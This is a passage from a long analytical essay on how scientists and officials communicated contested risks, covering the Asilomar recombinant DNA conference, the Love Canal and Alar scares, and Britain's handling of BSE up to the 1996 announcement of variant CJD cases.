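About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Berg had the final say over the guest list, which was mostly molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists also came, on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. Organised criticism had begun by then, but still came largely from scientists. On the third day participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People. The signatories, some of them molecular biologists, doubted that the field could regulate itself wisely and wanted the halt to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference.

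Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued that scientists could not only keep bacteria inside the laboratory but also cripple them so that they would die if they got out. His idea helped many participants see how work could resume. That evening a group stayed up late designing a safer virus for carrying genes.

Lawyers added a different kind of pressure on the third evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what might happen to researchers if their work hurt someone and suggested that the secretary of labor might have authority over their laboratories. Berg thought this session changed the outcome, because people who had been inclined to carry on as before now felt they could not leave without making recommendations.

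The organisers worked through the night on a statement. They had decided against a vote because they expected to lose it, but Brenner asked for one the next morning and the participants backed them by a huge margin. Only four or five people opposed the final text. One was Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, who said he could not support wording he had not seen. He later said that participants who disagreed had been afraid to speak, so the show of hands may overstate the level of agreement.

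Under the statement, scientists could resume most research, with stricter precautions where the estimated danger was greater, but would leave a few experiments undone. The new NIH advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

Most reporters wrote respectfully about the meeting, but that day's *Boston Globe* ran the front-page headline "Scientists to Resume Risky Work on Genes: Danger of Andromeda Strain Posed". *The Andromeda Strain* was Michael Crichton's 1969 bestseller about a microbe that wipes out an Arizona town. Some readers learned that the work was dangerous from the scientists' announcement that they were making it safer.

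### Making the danger a matter of containment

Baltimore opened the conference by saying it would not discuss biological weapons or the use of the new techniques for genetic engineering. That left the risk that someone would accidentally make a harmful organism and it would escape. If that is the danger, the obvious questions about any experiment are how likely an escape is and how much harm it would do, and the remedy is a better barrier.

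The NIH guidelines of June 1976 turned this reasoning into a scale of physical containment, from P1, which required little more than careful laboratory practice, to P4, which required a sealed facility of the kind used for the deadliest germs. Researchers could also use weakened bacteria as a biological barrier. Even the fiercest critics of the draft did not question the scale. When the advisory committee proposed weaker precautions in July 1975, 48 biologists petitioned the NIH for stricter ones, and the committee reworked its draft.

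Molecular biologists could act on this framing by estimating which experiments were riskier and building weaker bacteria, without anyone having to decide whether people should alter human genes. Berg and Baltimore defended the narrow agenda in interviews with Katja Grace, whose reply to the fire-alarm argument appeared above. They said that scientists had no control over germ warfare and no special authority on ethics. They also thought the conference reached agreement only because it kept to scientific questions. Berg contrasted it with later conferences on embryonic stem cells, where people talked past one another.

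Asilomar's narrow agenda focused the conference on what turned out to be the smaller danger. One of its working groups wrote that military use was perhaps the greatest danger of altered microorganisms, and urged governments to ban it by treaty. The accidents that Asilomar was meant to prevent never came, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer weapons. Discussing military use at the conference would probably not have stopped a secret Soviet programme, and Baltimore did write to the US arms control agency about the problem afterwards.

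### Cambridge and Congress

By the time the NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, scientists were answering a worry that other people were spreading. That same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should be doing this research. Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for it, some of its own biologists objected, and a local weekly had run an exposé. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes overflow audiences at this hearing and another in July.

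In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were not scientists and didn't know the abbreviations. The panel of scientists included Mark Ptashne of Harvard, who wanted the laboratory, and critics such as Ruth Hubbard of Harvard and Jonathan King of MIT. The council then voted 5–4 for a three-month halt, which it later extended by another three months. Although the council overruled the scientists, it used their scale to decide what to stop, and halted only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment.

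The council also set up a review board of residents. According to Cambridge Day, its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a physician and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and none had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. They unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules adapted from the NIH guidelines, and the council agreed in February 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted for the ordinance, making the vote unanimous. The ordinance required privately funded researchers to meet standards that the NIH could impose only on researchers it funded.

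The board's decision is good evidence that the scientists' framing lasted. Its members had no stake in the research and could have rejected containment as the remedy, but they adopted it and added local enforcement. They may also have found the case for containment stronger. *Cambridge Day* says the scientists who favoured the research argued better and had the existing data on their side.

The wider public's concerns were harder to confine to one subject. In March 1977 protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum sang "We shall not be cloned", and that spring *Time* ran a story called *Doomsday*. Headlines and protests are weaker evidence of public opinion than polls, since a loud minority could have produced them, but Congress was certainly paying attention.

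Senator Edward Kennedy complained after Asilomar that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1975 he proposed a commission to study new scientific developments, but the bill failed. His 1977 bill went much further. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* describes a federal commission that would license laboratories, send inspectors and impose daily fines. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that six of the commission's eleven members would have been non-biologists.

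Fields reports that many researchers asked Congress in the spring of 1977 for uniform national rules. Harvard lobbied for a clause that would let federal rules override local ones. Many scientists later turned against legislation when they saw how much control it might take from them. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over several years, and none became law.

### Who gained from speaking first

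Berg thought the scientists' greatest achievement was winning the public's trust. The scientists who raised the alarm were the ones who most wanted to do the experiments, so listeners had little reason to suspect them of exaggerating. The scientists also got rules that could change quickly. The NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, which would have been harder if Congress had written them into law.

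Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, credits the conference with making laboratories safer at a time when many newcomers to the field were sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth and pouring bacteria down the sink. She also thinks it helped scientists avoid regulation and stay on good terms with the public. But she doesn't assume that this was good for everyone else, because that depends on whether scientists or governments should regulate such work. She is also unsure whether the precautions would have averted a disaster if the danger had been real. Later experiments found that supposedly crippled *E. coli* could survive on nutrients from dead wild bacteria. Much of her evidence, including her interviews with Berg and Baltimore, comes from the scientists who ran the meeting and had reason to judge it favourably.

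Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a social history of the controversy, saw the same events as an attempt to keep control. Most participants worked in fields that stood to benefit from the research, few came from the health sciences, and none represented environmental interests. Krimsky thought the organisers' main concern was to avoid losing control of the issues, which they would have risked by inviting more outsiders. The organisers also refused to publish one working group's full report because they feared it would look like a minority report. Baltimore had warned participants that if they could not agree, others would decide for them. Singer wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation".

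In *Molecular Politics*, Wright compares how regulation of recombinant DNA developed in the United States and Britain. She treats scientists as one of several groups, including corporations, that were competing to control the technology. Much was still uncertain when governments dismantled the rules, so she rejects the idea that new evidence alone explains the change. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that self-regulation may have protected scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually made people distrust them.

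Hurlbut's claim is hard to test because people had many other reasons to distrust genetic engineering in later decades. Cambridge offers some support for letting outsiders decide. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that scientists credit the hearings with making the city a global centre of biotechnology. Clear local rules may have reassured companies, though many would probably have come anyway to be near Harvard and MIT.

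Krimsky's evidence that the organisers wanted control is convincing, but it does not show that they got it by speaking first. The physician and ethicist Leon Kass had published a widely read article on the social consequences of the new biology in 1971, before the Gordon Conference letter, and activists were already worried about genetic engineering. Kass and the activists had raised larger questions earlier, yet the containment scale became policy. Berg's group had proposed a remedy specific enough for an agency to adopt, and the agency they asked controlled most of the field's money. Speaking early helped because no rival set of rules existed, but without a usable proposal, an early warning might have left someone else to set the rules.

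### Would the rules have been stricter without Asilomar?

Berg and his critics agree that Asilomar helped scientists keep outside regulators away, but they disagree about whether that was good. Both sides may exaggerate the effect, admirers to credit the scientists with acting responsibly and critics to show how much power the scientists had. Asilomar's effect also depends on what would have happened without it.

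If the scientists had said nothing, there might have been little public alarm and no bills, because no accident forced the subject into the news. If that is right, their warnings led to the threat of legislation that Asilomar is supposed to have averted. Some of their colleagues predicted this, and one warned that the 1974 letter was an invitation to build a bureaucracy.

But scientists probably could not have stayed silent for long. Pollack and others were already uneasy, the technique was becoming easy enough for almost any biologist to use, and activists were watching for misconduct by scientists. If Berg's committee had not disclosed the risks, someone else might well have raised them as an accusation. The exposé in Cambridge suggests what could have followed. It led to a halt within weeks, and the NIH guidelines then gave the review board a way to end it. Without guidelines, residents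 with no training in biology would have had to write their own or keep the halt in place.

This supports having guidelines, but the guidelines did not necessarily depend on the conference. Berg's group had already asked the NIH for an advisory committee in its 1974 letter, and the agency's director promised prompt action on the day the group announced its recommendations. The NIH would probably have written some rules even without the Asilomar conference. The conference gave the agency a draft and broad scientific backing, which may have brought the rules sooner and made them easier to defend.

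Leadership by scientists did not always prevent legal regulation. Brenner helped organise Asilomar and other British researchers attended, but Fredrickson notes that Britain gave its Health and Safety Executive statutory authority over recombinant DNA work. Britain's political system is different enough to make the comparison imperfect, but the British case weakens the claim that American legislators didn't act because scientists had behaved responsibly.

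In the United States, falling estimates of the hazard probably mattered at least as much. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, scientists saw no serious risk that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous gut pathogen. Opponents of the bills then argued that new knowledge and the absence of any actual harm had made legislation unnecessary. Support for the bills weakened as this evidence appeared, which is consistent with the evidence having had an effect. Critics can reply that the people producing the reassuring estimates often wanted the rules relaxed. But the estimates have held up on accidents. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

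Berg thought money mattered more. He thought Congress lost interest in a ban after the biotechnology company Genentech was founded and first sold shares, because restricting the work now meant restricting a new industry. The share sale took place in 1980, too late to explain why the 1977 bills failed, but the company was founded in 1976, and the prospect of making insulin in bacteria was well known by the time of the hearings.

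The scientists' early warning had a clearer effect on what the rules covered than on whether Congress passed a law. Even Kennedy's inspectors would mainly have enforced laboratory safety rules. His bill lost support while scientists were lobbying against it, companies were promising useful drugs, and the feared accidents had not happened. If a laboratory worker had caught a serious infection from a recombinant organism that summer, the trust scientists had earned at Asilomar might not have been enough to stop the bill.

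## Love Canal and Alar: contested science during a public scare

The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA told the public about a danger it had not heard of. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, residents already feared a buried chemical dump when scientists began to argue over how much harm it was doing. A decade later, experts had a similar argument about Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, after a television programme convinced many parents that it could give their children cancer. Kuran and Sunstein use both scares as examples of availability cascades, in which people come to believe a claim partly because they keep hearing it. They think doubters who kept quiet helped both scares grow.

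### The dump and the "time bomb"

Hooker Chemical filled an abandoned canal with waste between 1942 and 1953, covered it with soil and sold the land to the school board for a dollar. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) puts the total at about 21,800 tons of at least 200 chemicals. Soon a school stood on the edge of the dump and houses surrounded the site. After unusually wet weather in 1976 and 1977, some of the waste came to the surface.

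Accounts differ on who became alarmed first. Kuran and Sunstein write that in early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump but did not consider them threatening. According to the University at Buffalo Libraries' *Love Canal Chronologies*, the agency concluded that May that the vapours in the basements were a serious health threat. If the chronology is right, federal experts were worried before Lois Gibbs, the resident who later led the campaign, started knocking on doors in June.

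The local health department tried to calm people with test results that showed no leukaemia and no abnormal blood counts, but did not explain what the numbers meant. One mother of three sick children looked at the sheet of figures, began to cry and asked whether she was going to die.

In August 1978 the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency, citing a "great and imminent peril." He wanted pregnant women and children under two to move out temporarily. Gibbs asked him what the dump would do to everyone else if it could hurt pregnant women and small children. Later that month the governor, Hugh Carey, who was running for re-election, agreed to relocate the 239 families nearest the canal. In September Whalen published a report, *Love Canal: Public Health Time Bomb*.

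Whalen's language had a legal purpose. State law required him to find a "great and imminent peril" before he could use his emergency powers, and the declaration also supported a request for federal disaster money. The governor's panel on the Love Canal studies (1980), five physicians whom Carey later appointed with Lewis Thomas as chairman, accepted that there was a reason for the "time bomb" announcement but did not think the reason was good enough. Hundreds of families outside the first relocation zone were still living there after hearing from their own health commissioner that they lived near a time bomb.

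According to the Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight Love Canal* (2022), most of the working-class residents could not afford to move without government help. Their houses had lost nearly all their value, so proof that the chemicals had harmed them was probably their best hope of leaving.

Beverly Paigen, a cancer researcher who advised the homeowners, surveyed their health and presented her results to a congressional subcommittee in March 1979. The Thomas panel praised her for taking on a difficult task but found her report impossible to interpret. She had relied on questionnaires from a narrowly selected group, had no adequate comparison group, and had not checked the reported illnesses medically. Nursing Clio (2017) argues that state health officials set out to discredit her work to avoid paying for relocation. The two accounts are compatible, since her survey was weak and the state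 had a financial motive for rejecting it.

### Thirty-six blood samples

In January 1980 the Biogenics Corporation of Houston took blood from 36 Love Canal residents for the EPA and judged that eleven had abnormal chromosomes. The government was suing Hooker, and according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Polluted science at Love Canel*, the agency wanted a small exploratory study quickly for the lawsuit.

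Everybody has some damaged chromosomes. Viral infections, X-rays, sunlight and age all add to the damage, so eleven out of 36 residents means little unless one knows how many of 36 similar people from another neighbourhood would have had the same result. A laboratory should grow both sets of cells at the same time, and the person who examines them should not know which are which, because recognising damage takes some judgement. Dante Picciano, who ran the study, had no control group of this kind and compared the residents with people he had tested earlier. In his report, he linked the damage to the dump and warned of cancer, miscarriages and birth defects. He also wrote that the lack of controls called for prudence in interpreting the results.

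Federal officials had hoped to check the findings before releasing them, but Time's *The Neighborhood of Fear* reports that somebody leaked them to residents and the press. EPA staff rushed to Niagara Falls and gave the participants their results one by one. Phyllis Whitenight, who had already lost a breast to cancer, learned that she and her husband both had abnormal chromosomes.

On 19 May residents held two EPA officials in the homeowners' office for nearly six hours. Gibbs later told Retro Report's *Toxic Waste in the Neighborhood* that people felt the officials could live at Love Canal too if it was so safe. On 21 May President Carter declared an emergency that allowed about 700 more families to leave temporarily at public expense.

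The experts' doubts were public by then. On the same day, a Department of Health and Human Services panel announced that the study did not support even tentative conclusions. The panel had seen only the written report, because Picciano would not release his data unless he could choose one of the panel's members. In the EPA's announcement (1980) of the relocation, deputy administrator Barbara Blum called the health studies preliminary. She said the government would normally wait for independent confirmation, but the studies together suggested enough danger to justify moving people while researchers did better ones.

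Carey created the Thomas panel on 4 June, two weeks after the emergency, and it reported in October. Kuran and Sunstein mistakenly place it before this decision and present it as a sober correction that had no effect. The panel found that nobody had demonstrated acute illness from the chemicals, and that long-term harm had been neither established nor ruled out. It condemned the EPA for starting such a study without outside review. Experts had still not settled the matter. In August the geneticist Margery Shaw had examined Picciano's slides and confirmed his findings in all essential details, but her agreement that the cells looked damaged could not make up for the missing control group.

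### What happened to the residents' health

Bender and Preston's *Cytogenetic Patterns in Persons Living near Love Canal* later made the proper comparison. It compared blood taken in late 1981 and early 1982 from 46 current and former residents, including 17 from the 1980 study, with blood from 44 matched people elsewhere in the city. Michael Bender had been one of Picciano's critics on the federal panel, but the analysts did not know whose blood they were examining. The paper found no significant difference between the groups. This counts heavily against the original alarm about chromosomes, though damage from the chemicals might have faded in the three years since the families nearest the canal had left.

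Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that no one had yet proved that the contamination at Love Canal had ever put anyone at significant risk. In one of the state health department's longer studies, Gensburg and colleagues followed 6,181 former residents through 1996. They found 4 percent more deaths than expected from the rates in New York State outside New York City, a difference that chance could easily explain. Deaths from heart attacks were 39 percent above the state rate but no higher than in the surrounding county. Deaths from injuries, including accidents and suicides, were 41 percent above the state rate. The researchers could not rule out an effect of the chemicals or of psychological stress. If stress contributed, the scare itself may have caused some of the harm.

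*Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) found slightly fewer cancers than expected overall. Bladder and kidney cancers were more than 40 percent above the state rate, but there were few cases. The kidney result is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer cases than expected to more than two and a half times as many.

The clearest sign of harm was in premature births. Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents*, found that women had significantly more premature babies while they lived near the canal than women in the rest of the state. This could be a fluke, because researchers checked many outcomes, but the contamination was real. Austin and colleagues also describe an analysis of stored blood in which the people who had lived closest to the canal had higher levels of two of the chemicals.

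None of these studies can show what would have happened if the families had stayed. Before the final results came out, Gibbs complained that the department's work was too narrow and amounted to a "final whitewash" (Scott, 2008, *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration*).

*When laypeople are right and experts are wrong* uses Love Canal to argue that deciding which kind of mistake to risk is partly a value judgment. Scientists can report a harm that isn't real or miss one that is. The usual statistical tests strictly limit the chance of the first mistake, which makes the second more likely when the study covers only a small neighbourhood. A scientist deciding whether to publish may prefer to risk missing a real effect, but a pregnant woman deciding whether to stay in her house may prefer to risk a false alarm.

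### An apple with a skull and crossbones

Daminozide, sold as Alar, kept apples on the tree longer and made them look better. It contains and breaks down into UDMH, which caused tumours in rodents at high doses. On 26 February 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported on a study by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. The presenter, in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones, called Alar the most potent cancer-causing chemical in the food supply. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported an estimated audience of 40 million.

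The NRDC calculated that Alar would cause cancer in about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children, or between 4,700 and 6,200 of them. The EPA's estimates were much lower, but writers on the dispute disagree about the figures. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, which defends the NRDC, gives a figure five times as high as the one in Kuran and Sunstein. SourceWatch's *Alar and apples* adds an estimate from Consumers Union, which did its own tests on apples.

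| Who made the estimate | Cancers per million exposed | Equivalent to one in | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRDC | about 240 | 4,200 | Kuran and Sunstein |
| EPA | 45 | about 22,000 | HuffPost |
| EPA | 9 | 111,000 | Kuran and Sunstein |
| EPA, later analysis | 4 | 250,000 | Kuran and Sunstein |
| Consumers Union | 5 | 200,000 | SourceWatch |

The NRDC's estimate was between five and sixty times the EPA's, depending on which official figure one uses. Part of the gap came from assumptions about children, since the EPA's calculations treated the whole population as adults. The NRDC also used a newer but smaller survey of what people ate.

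Some also doubted the animal evidence. The American Council on Science and Health, a frequent critic of health scares, points out in *An Unhappy Anniversary* that 80 percent of the male mice in one study died early from the toxic dose, not from cancer. A United Nations panel later concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people, but the EPA has continued to class it as a probable human carcinogen, according to EBSCO.

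Schools took apples off their menus, and one caller asked officials whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Purchases fell by 50 to 60 percent that spring, by some estimates in HuffPost. Growers in Washington State alone lost at least $125 million in six months. The growers asked Uniroyal, Alar's manufacturer, to withdraw it, and the company stopped selling it for use in the United States before the end of the year.

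### Were the doubters silent?

Kuran and Sunstein argue that doubters stay silent because they fear looking callous, especially when children seem to be in danger. At Love Canal, they write, people who questioned the frightening studies risked being treated as accessories to a cover-up. Officials may even exaggerate their concern before anyone presses them, to protect themselves in case the public later decides that a spill was dangerous. Agencies may also finish their checks only after people have made up their minds.

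Some officials may well have felt this, and their silence would have left few records. But Kuran and Sunstein's account of Love Canal names no official who endorsed the danger while privately dismissing it, and many people expressed doubts openly. The local health department did so in 1978, state officials rejected Paigen's findings, and federal reviewers dismissed the chromosome study within days of its release. Experts who raised the alarm also suffered for it, as Paigen's treatment shows.

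A representative of one juice maker told Holmes (1989) that he had offered *60 Minutes* a spokesperson before its broadcast on Alar, and that the producer had given him the impression that apples would come up only in passing. In March the Food and Drug Administration announced that Alar-treated apples were safe to eat.

The reassurances also competed with what the EPA had said. *How 'Bout Them Apples?*, the Environmental Working Group's defence of the broadcast, reports that the government's top pesticide regulator admitted on the programme that Alar would be too carcinogenic to win approval as a new chemical. A parent who heard that would have needed a good explanation of why it was still acceptable on apples. At Love Canal and in the apple scare, the doubters' main difficulty seems to have been that frightened people had reasons not to rely on them.

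### Kuran and Sunstein's remedies

Kuran and Sunstein recommend that outside scientists check an agency's evidence before it acts, and that the agency publicise their findings. The reviewers could stay anonymous, because they too might be afraid to question a popular claim. Kuran and Sunstein also propose a public website that would compare risks, with a simple summary above the technical detail, and let both sides of a dispute post their evidence. The site would also publish surveys comparing what people say anonymously with what they say openly, which could reveal hidden doubt. To protect regulators from sudden public demands, a congressional committee and a stronger White House office would rank risks and weigh the costs of each response against its benefits.

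The case for peer review is strong. The Thomas panel recommended it too, and a competent reviewer would have immediately asked about the control group. But the review needed to happen before anyone drew blood, because results can leak before they are checked for publication. Peer review also would not have stopped Paigen, who did her survey as a private citizen.

A website would have helped less with Alar, because the corrected numbers were not obviously reassuring. If a risk of one in 4,200 meant roughly 5,000 children, then one in 111,000 still meant about 200, and one in 250,000 about 90. Kuran and Sunstein themselves call the last figure a nontrivial risk. Their better argument is that more expensive apples could cause more deaths than Alar did, if children ate less fruit. But parents could see that growers had other ways of producing apples.

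The Alar case also counts against insulating regulators further, because regulators who are free to ignore the public may leave a worry unanswered until somebody else exploits it. According to NRDC's *All About Alar*, the EPA proposed a ban after an investigation in 1984, backed down, and then did much the same in January 1989. The NRDC was not a neutral source, but the agency's slowness gave *60 Minutes* much of its story.

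### Facts, values and who bears the doubt

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argue in *Fear of Democracy* that better information would not end such disputes. They were replying to *Laws of Fear* (2005), in which Sunstein again wanted politically insulated experts to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation. They contend that people see risks in ways that fit their ideas of a good society, and that this also helps explain why experts disagree. Someone who distrusts large companies may readily believe that Hooker poisoned a neighbourhood, while someone who admires business may suspect hysteria. An agency that overrides a fear that expresses a value also overrides the value, though it may claim only to have corrected an error.

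Kahan and colleagues concede that this might be the best argument for Sunstein's plan, because it would keep the law out of bitter fights over whose ideal society should win. Kuran and Sunstein had already accepted in 1999 that people may reasonably mind one risk more than another of the same size, as long as they start from the best available facts. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how far anyone can separate facts from values.

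Some of the scientific questions at Love Canal can be separated from value judgements. Scientists can use a control group to test whether eleven abnormal results in 36 are unusual, whatever they think of chemical companies, but that test can't settle whether families should have to stay in their houses in the meantime. According to Nursing Clio, Paigen wrote that her disagreement with the state's scientists was ethical because it required a value judgement. Carter gave the families the benefit of the doubt by moving them before the evidence was in, a decision Blum defended as prudent. Proving the chromosome study worthless would not have shown that this decision was wrong.

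The cultural explanation works less well for the neighbourhood itself. Kuran and Sunstein describe feuding neighbours who made peace and compared the air readings from their homes. Residents may have held different views about business and government, but they all lived near the dump and faced a collapse in house prices.

### If the doubters had spoken earlier

Earlier doubts would probably not have prevented the first relocation in 1978, because there were chemicals in the basements and the state's health commissioner, Robert Whalen, was calling them a peril. A more careful description of the danger might have spared the families farther away some fear, but to give one, Whalen would have needed a law that released money without requiring him to announce an imminent peril.

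The second relocation depended more on a particular piece of science. Criticism in the last few days could hardly have stopped it, since the EPA acknowledged the weakness of the evidence as it acted. The better opportunity to prevent it came in 1978, when the state asked the EPA to pay for health studies that included chromosome tests, and the agency refused. If scientists had done a controlled study then, and its findings had matched Bender and Preston's, there would have been no frightening result to leak in May 1980. The remaining families might have waited much longer for help, though they might still have got it, because they had been campaigning for nearly two years and Carter was seeking re-election.

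The Love Canal scare also helped Superfund pass. This 1980 law set aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. The EPA had begun drafting such a law before the scare, so some version might have passed anyway. Kuran and Sunstein claim only that a committee comparing risks might have kept the fund smaller. To argue for a smaller fund, experts would have had to show that the money could save more lives elsewhere, which is a different task from finding faults in a blood study.

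Companies and regulators were already moving against Alar before the broadcast, so people who doubted its danger had little chance of saving it. Gerber and Mott's had stopped accepting treated apples by 1986, and ACSH says that on 1 February 1989 the EPA ordered a phase-out to finish by the end of July 1990. The NRDC describes the EPA's move as a proposal that the agency failed to carry through, so the broadcast may have made the ban more certain as well as faster.

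Experts had a better chance of protecting the growers. According to Holmes, only about 5 percent of American apple growers used Alar, yet shoppers avoided apples in general. An expert who told parents early on how to find untreated fruit would have given them an alternative to throwing out all their apples, without having to settle the dispute over the mouse studies. The Food and Drug Administration told them that treated apples were safe. HuffPost reports that sales stayed well below normal until late 1989, when the EPA published its order cancelling Alar's use, and then reached a record in 1990. The end of the news coverage may explain some of that recovery, but shoppers seem to have found the removal of Alar more convincing than the assurance that it was harmless.

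## BSE in Britain, 1986–1996: officials reassure and withhold doubts

Reassurance failed quickly at Love Canal and in the apple scare because frightened people had reasons not to rely on it. In Britain, ministers and government scientists told the public for years that BSE, a new cattle disease, was very unlikely to harm them, and most people went on eating beef. Then ten young people developed a fatal brain disease, probably from eating infected meat.

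Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", leaves a cow's brain full of tiny holes, makes the animal stagger and always kills it. Most scientists think the cause is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins misfold. BSE spread because farmers gave cattle feed that contained the remains of other cattle. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), is also always fatal, and most of its victims have been young. Symptoms take about five years to appear in cattle and can take more than a decade in people, so for years nobody could tell whether people were catching it.

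The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) contains the best evidence on what officials said and why. The judge Lord Phillips led the inquiry, which sat for nearly three years. The government told it to judge the official response up to 20 March 1996 by what people knew at the time, which gives some protection against hindsight.

### From "remote" to "safe"

Government pathologists identified BSE in late 1986. That December one of them, Raymond Bradley, warned colleagues that if BSE was a cattle form of scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, it could badly damage exports and might affect people. For the first half of 1987 the government's veterinary laboratory told outsiders very little about BSE. Farm vets who had not heard of the disease were unlikely to report it, so the secrecy may have slowed the search for its cause.

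According to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, the agriculture minister Nick Brown told MPs that ministers were aware from 24 February 1988 of civil servants' concerns about a possible danger to people and did not share them with the public. Brown was a Labour minister describing a Conservative government, but he said he was keeping to the inquiry's findings.

In April 1988 the government appointed a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. Its report came out the following February, and the government's statement in Hansard repeated its conclusion that the risk to humans "appears remote". The reasoning relied on scrapie, a disease that sheep had been getting for at least 200 years. Nobody had found that it harmed the people who ate them. Government scientists assumed that cattle had caught BSE from feed containing the remains of sheep with scrapie.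 If BSE was scrapie in cattle and had not changed when it crossed species, it probably would not infect people either.

Both conditions were guesses, and the working party warned in its report that the implications would be "extremely serious" if its assessment was wrong.

According to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998), Southwood later told the inquiry that Sir Derek Andrews, the top civil servant at the agriculture ministry, had said he hoped the group's recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this and said there was no record of it. Southwood also said he had worried about being pilloried for wasting public money.

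Southwood was more candid about vaccines, some of which manufacturers made with material from cattle. According to Farmers Weekly's *Health Dept played down BSE threat* (1999), he admitted that the group had played down the possibility of vaccines transmitting BSE. It feared that a stronger warning would scare people into refusing established vaccines, and that some would die as a result.

This is the strongest reason anyone gave for withholding a doubt about BSE, because measles and whooping cough were certain to kill some unvaccinated children, while nobody knew whether BSE could infect people. But the argument applies only to what the group told the public. Manufacturers could have replaced the cattle material without anyone missing an injection, if somebody had told them why it was urgent. Farmers Weekly reports a claim that the Department of Health failed to pass the scientists' concerns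 on to the industry.

Over the next few years, the working party's provisional opinion came to be treated almost as fact. According to the BSE Inquiry, the government told people for ten years that there was no evidence BSE could pass to humans, that it was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and that beef was safe to eat.

The first statement was true until the human cases appeared, but it gave people almost no information. If the disease takes ten years to cause symptoms, doctors will see no cases in the first few years whether or not people are catching it. Suppose a scientist in early 1989 thought there was a 5 percent chance that BSE could infect humans. After another year without a human case, her estimate should still have been about 5 percent.

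"Beef is safe" had a different flaw, because it depended on a precaution. In November 1989 the government banned the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection, including the brain and spinal cord, from human food. Officials who called beef safe often meant that it was safe as long as slaughterhouses removed these organs, but they did not always say so. The BSE Inquiry found that such statements gave people the impression that BSE could not infect humans.

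### A cat, a hamburger and a dissenter

In May 1990 a Siamese cat in Bristol turned out to have died of a disease like BSE. Cats were not known to catch scrapie. If the cat had got BSE from its food, BSE could infect an animal that scrapie apparently did not, and the comparison with scrapie in sheep became much less reassuring. The case did not prove that people were in danger, but it should have made a careful scientist raise her 5 percent estimate of the risk.

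The story received wide coverage. Beef sales fell, and some education authorities took beef off school menus. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter, Cordelia, in front of the cameras at a boat show in Ipswich. The government's chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, announced that everyone, including children and hospital patients, could eat British beef safely.

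The hamburger showed that Gummer believed what he was saying, and a parent might reasonably take some comfort from that, but it was not evidence about BSE. Gummer could be sincere and still be wrong, and his confidence came from the same scientific advice that the cat's case had just cast doubt on.

Sales recovered, but it is hard to say how much Gummer or Acheson contributed, since the news also moved on and no human cases followed. Officials were not hiding the facts. People knew about the cat, and according to the BSE Inquiry, the growing evidence that BSE might not behave like scrapie was public throughout. But the government did not tell people that human infection now looked more likely.

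Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at the University of Leeds, spoke openly about the danger. He wanted the government to slaughter every herd in which BSE had appeared, and he warned a committee of MPs that Britain could virtually lose a generation of people if the worst fears came true. In July 1990 the committee reported that Lacey drew sensational conclusions from incomplete evidence and seemed to have lost touch with the real world.

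The MPs were right that Lacey was extrapolating, and his worst case was wrong by an enormous margin. But he was right that BSE might infect people and that the government was too confident it would not. His critics could attack his most extreme forecast and avoid this more modest claim, which was much harder to answer. Lacey made this easier by putting the two together. Other scientists could also see from his treatment that they might suffer for dissenting publicly, although it is impossible to know how many kept quiet because of it.

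A later dissenter, the eminent neuropathologist Sir Bernard Tomlinson, was harder to dismiss. In December 1995 he said on BBC radio that he no longer ate beefburgers. More schools stopped serving beef. Doctors had already reported Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in teenagers, which was extremely unusual, so Tomlinson added to a worry that was already growing. The health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, replied on television that there was "no conceivable risk".

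### The announcement of 20 March 1996

Less than four months later, Dorrell told Parliament that ten young people had contracted a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, probably from exposure to BSE. The government's scientific advisers thought the most likely explanation was that the patients had eaten infected tissue before the offal ban of 1989.

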